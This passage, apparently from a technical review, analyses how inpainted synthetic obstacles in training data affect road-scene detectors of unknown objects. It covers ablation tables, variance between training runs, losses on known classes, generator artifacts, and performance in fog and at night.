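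| 25% | 40.0 | 29.9 | 26.1 | 46.4 |
| 50% | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| 70% | 39.2 | 31.0 | 25.5 | 48.1 |
| 100% | 38.7 | 32.2 | 26.0 | 48.7 |

The first row is the control for matching scenes, and its low scores show that street scenes alone don't produce the result. A quarter of the altered images gives most of the benefit with almost no loss on known classes. Using all of them adds another 2.3 points on RoadObstacle21 and Lost and Found and nothing on RoadAnomaly21, and it lowers the score on known classes by 1.3 points. A random quarter would still contain about 3,900 inserted objects, or more than 40 per class on average, so this result doesn't mean that a few classes would be enough.

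The jump from 0% to 25% somewhat exaggerates the benefit. All boxes from the detector in the first row count as unknown, so correct boxes on cars can lower its AP. The number of obstacles found is a fairer comparison. On Lost and Found, the detector trained with inserted objects found 1,245 of 1,928 obstacles and drew 2,565 false boxes. The detector trained without them found 553 and drew 3,932 false boxes. The detector trained with inserted objects drew fewer boxes in total, so a larger number of boxes can't explain why it found more than twice as many obstacles there.

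On RoadObstacle21, the detector trained with inserted objects returned 945 boxes, and the other detector returned 286. The other detector might have found more obstacles at a lower confidence threshold, but its AP, which covers a range of thresholds, suggests that lowering the threshold would not close the gap.

Matching scenes provided part of the benefit for two of the three detectors. Ilyas and colleagues added the Cityscapes images with inserted objects, which resemble Lost and Found in country and camera. AP on Lost and Found then rose from 29.2 to 33.5 for Grounding DINO and from 27.0 to 30.3 for the Swin-L version, but fell by 1.3 for ResNet-50. Results on the other two test sets hardly changed. Adding 2,000 BDD100K images, which match none of the test sets, raised AP for the first two detectors by only about one more point.

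The Cityscapes images also added 5,568 inserted objects, but if those had caused the gain, the other test sets should have improved too. A tester could confirm this by adding the same Cityscapes images without inserted objects.

### Correct boxes and labels

Changing the boxes around the inserted objects had a larger effect than any other ablation. When the training data kept the replaced object's box, AP was 1.3 on RoadObstacle21 and 1.9 on Lost and Found. With boxes that Grounding DINO had fitted to the new objects, AP was 46.9 and 29.3. AP on known classes differed by less than a point.

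The near-zero results could come from loose boxes rather than missed obstacles, since training on loose boxes may teach a detector to predict them. If an obstacle fills a third of each predicted box, the IoU is 0.33 and no box counts as a detection at the usual thresholds, even if there is a box around every obstacle. Measuring recall at an IoU threshold of 0.1 would show how many of the misses are due to poor fit.

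Labelling errors also affect known classes. AP for cars was 51.0 when the 1,307 cars that Stable Diffusion had regenerated by mistake kept the "unknown" label. Restoring the original cars and their labels raised it to 54.7.

### Variation between training runs

Training the same detector twice on the same data gives slightly different results, because the image order and other choices are random. Ilyas and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 version three times. After the second pass through the data, the standard deviation of AP across the three runs was 0.1 on both RoadObstacle21 and RoadAnomaly21, and 1.2 on Lost and Found.

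The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, or about 1.7 points on Lost and Found. If each figure for class removal comes from one run, the 1.5-point loss on Lost and Found could easily be chance. The 1.5-point loss on RoadObstacle21 looks more reliable, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and the standard deviation there was 0.6 to 1.0 points after other passes. For Grounding DINO, the standard deviation on RoadAnomaly21 was 1.3 points, which is too large to tell whether removing the test classes hurt less than removing others, but much smaller than the gain from a better class name.

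These figures already include a technique that steadies the results. At each training step, the program updates a running average of the weights:

new average = 0.995 × old average + 0.005 × current weights

Without this averaging, the standard deviation after the second pass was 2.6 on RoadObstacle21 and 2.1 on Lost and Found, so differences of one or two points would mean little.

Training length had a larger effect than removing classes. Between the first and fourth passes, AP on known classes rose from about 34 to 41. Meanwhile, AP on unknown objects fell from 49.3 to 47.7 on RoadObstacle21, from 26.8 to 24.5 on RoadAnomaly21 and from 36.1 to 27.5 on Lost and Found. Grounding DINO showed the same pattern on all three sets.

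These scores should not fall if more training on inserted objects kept improving the detector's general ability to find unknown ones. The detector may be adapting too closely to the generated objects or to the nuImages scenes, or it may be losing what it learned in pretraining. Ilyas and colleagues also compared training settings by their results on these test sets, so the best setting may look slightly better than it would on new roads. Choosing the setting on a separate validation set of real unknown objects would avoid this.

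### The cost to known classes

Adding objects lowered the ResNet-50 detector's AP on known classes from 40.8 to 38.8, but AP fell more for some classes than for others. The table also shows how many labels of each class the training data lost when new objects replaced known ones.

| Class | Original labels | Labels removed | AP before | AP after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 46,745 | 18% | 58.3 | 57.1 | 1.2 |
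| Pedestrian | 32,210 | 0% | 42.3 | 41.4 | 0.9 |
| Truck | 8,029 | 33% | 42.8 | 40.6 | 2.2 |
| Motorcycle | 3,406 | 23% | 47.3 | 44.9 | 2.4 |
| Bicycle | 2,285 | 37% | 35.8 | 32.3 | 3.5 |
| Bus | 1,987 | 0% | 42.4 | 41.7 | 0.7 |
| Trailer | 636 | 33% | 16.6 | 13.4 | 3.2 |

Bicycles and trailers lost the most. Both were already rare, and the program replaced about a third of them. A detector can still learn what cars look like from the 38,100 that are left, but 429 trailers may no longer show it enough different shapes. Buses were rarer than bicycles but lost only 0.7 points, and the program never replaced a bus, so rarity alone doesn't explain the loss.

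Pedestrians and buses kept all their labels, so their losses of 0.9 and 0.7 points roughly indicate the loss caused by the extra class itself. If the extra class lowers every class's score by about 0.8 points, replacement accounts for the other 1.2 points of the average loss. A developer could avoid much of the loss from replacement by placing new objects only on free road, or by replacing only common classes such as cars. Placing them only on free road would reduce the variety of positions, however, so the effect on detecting unknown objects would need checking.

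### Whether detectors learn traces of the generator

Because every generated object in SynOE-OD's training images is labelled unknown, the detector could learn to find traces of the generator instead of learning about unknown objects in general. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) shows how easily networks use such traces. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses the whole picture before the edit and rebuilds it afterwards, which removes some fine detail and camera noise everywhere, even far from the new object.

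They used images from four datasets, including Cityscapes, to test classifiers meant to recognise edited photographs. The table shows how often one of these classifiers labelled an image as fake.

| Image | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1% |
| Real photograph after compression and rebuilding only | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainting | 89% |
| Inpainting with the original background restored | 11% |

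The classifier responded almost entirely to the lost detail rather than the painted object. The same happened when Nebioglu and colleagues trained networks themselves. A CLIP-based network trained on ordinary inpainted images was 98% accurate on such images, but only 60% accurate once they restored the background (guessing would give 50%). It reached 75% when they trained it on images with restored backgrounds, so the painted region still contained some usable traces.

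SynOE-OD puts each repainted square back into the scene, so the patch of street around a new object probably carries this trace too. De Jorge and colleagues' POC pipeline restores the street except close to the object, so it leaves fewer traces. The classifiers in these experiments only had to spot edits, and an object detector may rely less on such traces.

SynOE-OD's success on real obstacles shows that it doesn't depend entirely on such traces, but it may still depend on them partly. A much higher AP on new generated objects than on real ones of similar size would suggest that it does.

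Earlier benchmark results show why testers need both real and artificial obstacles. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) included real images from Lost and Found partly to identify methods that detect signs of image editing instead of the anomaly. One tested method, which estimates how common a pixel's features are, had an AP of 62.1 on pasted objects and 4.3 on real ones. The real obstacles were also much smaller, which lowers AP for any method.

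A second comparison points more directly to the editing. Blum and colleagues regularly made new test images by pasting objects from the web into Cityscapes scenes. Between March and June 2019, they added blur and glow to make the pasted objects look more like camera images. The same method's result fell from 78.9 to 41.9, while the result for a softmax-based method stayed at about 18. The objects also changed, but the steady softmax result suggests they weren't much harder to recognise. The method whose result fell had never trained on pasted objects, so even a method trained without artificial outliers can respond to how a test image was made.

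The most direct control is to insert known objects by the same process. De Jorge and colleagues do this in their test images and, in one experiment, in training. When they taught the three networks to name animals, they made a second training set that also contained generated cars, people and other known classes, so that being generated no longer marked an object as an animal. On real photographs of animals, Segmenter's score rose from 92.4 to 93.1 and ConvNeXt's from 65.5 to 69.8, while DeepLabv3+'s fell from 30.4 to 28.1. Recognition of known classes in the photographs improved by 10 to 18 points.

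That experiment concerns named animals, not a general "unknown" class. De Jorge and colleagues included no generated known objects in their training images for unknown objects. SynOE-OD could have included generated known objects as a control by keeping the cars that Stable Diffusion painted by mistake and labelling them "car". UNCOVER has a partial version of this control because its borrowed photographs also contain labelled cars and people.

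### Unknown objects in fog and at night

Most tests of unknown objects use clear daytime scenes. Fishyscapes adds artificial fog to some images but leaves the pasted object clear, so it doesn't test how well a method would find an obstacle that fog partly hides.

De Jorge and colleagues painted the same 25 classes of unknown object into Cityscapes images, street scenes from India, and ACDC's images of bad weather and night. The table gives AP over pixels.

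| Method and training objects | Cityscapes | India | Bad weather and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly, pasted COCO objects | 93.9 | 85.5 | 72.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly, inpainted test classes | 95.8 | 87.7 | 74.5 |
| RPL, pasted COCO objects | 88.4 | 78.7 | 65.4 |
| RPL, inpainted test classes | 93.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 |

In bad conditions, AP fell by about 21 to 23 points for three of the four models, but by only 7.5 points for RPL trained on inpainted objects. Adding objects that look more realistic may therefore help in such conditions, but Mask2Anomaly gained little from them, so the benefit depends on the method.

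Unknown objects kept high anomaly scores in all three settings, but the scores of ordinary pixels rose in unfamiliar scenes. In one example, the night sky scored particularly high. The main problem was false alarms rather than missed objects. Real fog might cause more misses than this test shows, because the generator may render a distant animal more clearly than a camera would record it.

De Jorge and colleagues argue that tests of unknown objects should avoid such changes of scene, because developers will use these systems in areas that the training data represent well. Avoiding them also makes it easier to measure the effect of the object alone. But a car will meet unknown objects at night too, so its developer also needs results for unknown objects and scene changes together.

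*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, a benchmark of 468 real photographs from the web with 48 types of unknown object. Of these photographs, 250 show clear weather and 218 show rain, snow, fog, night or other difficult conditions. Xia, Yu and colleagues report that leading segmentation methods performed much worse in such scenes. The photographs differ in place and object as well as weather, so the benchmark can't show how much of the loss each factor causes. Liu and colleagues also argue, in their work on ClimaOoD, that 468 images are too few for a reliable evaluation.

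*DriveOSS* (2026) provides lidar scans of unknown road objects in several kinds of weather. Its rainy scans contain visibly fewer points from the road surface, so a method that identifies obstacles by how they stand out from the road may have less to compare them with.

All of these tests score pixels or lidar points, so they don't measure whether a camera detector would draw a box around an unknown object in fog or at night. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, ordinary detectors lost half or more of their AP at night even on known classes. Testers could measure how night affects the detection of unknown objects by placing the same obstacles at the same spots on a closed road by day and by night, then comparing unknown recall at the same number of false boxes per image.
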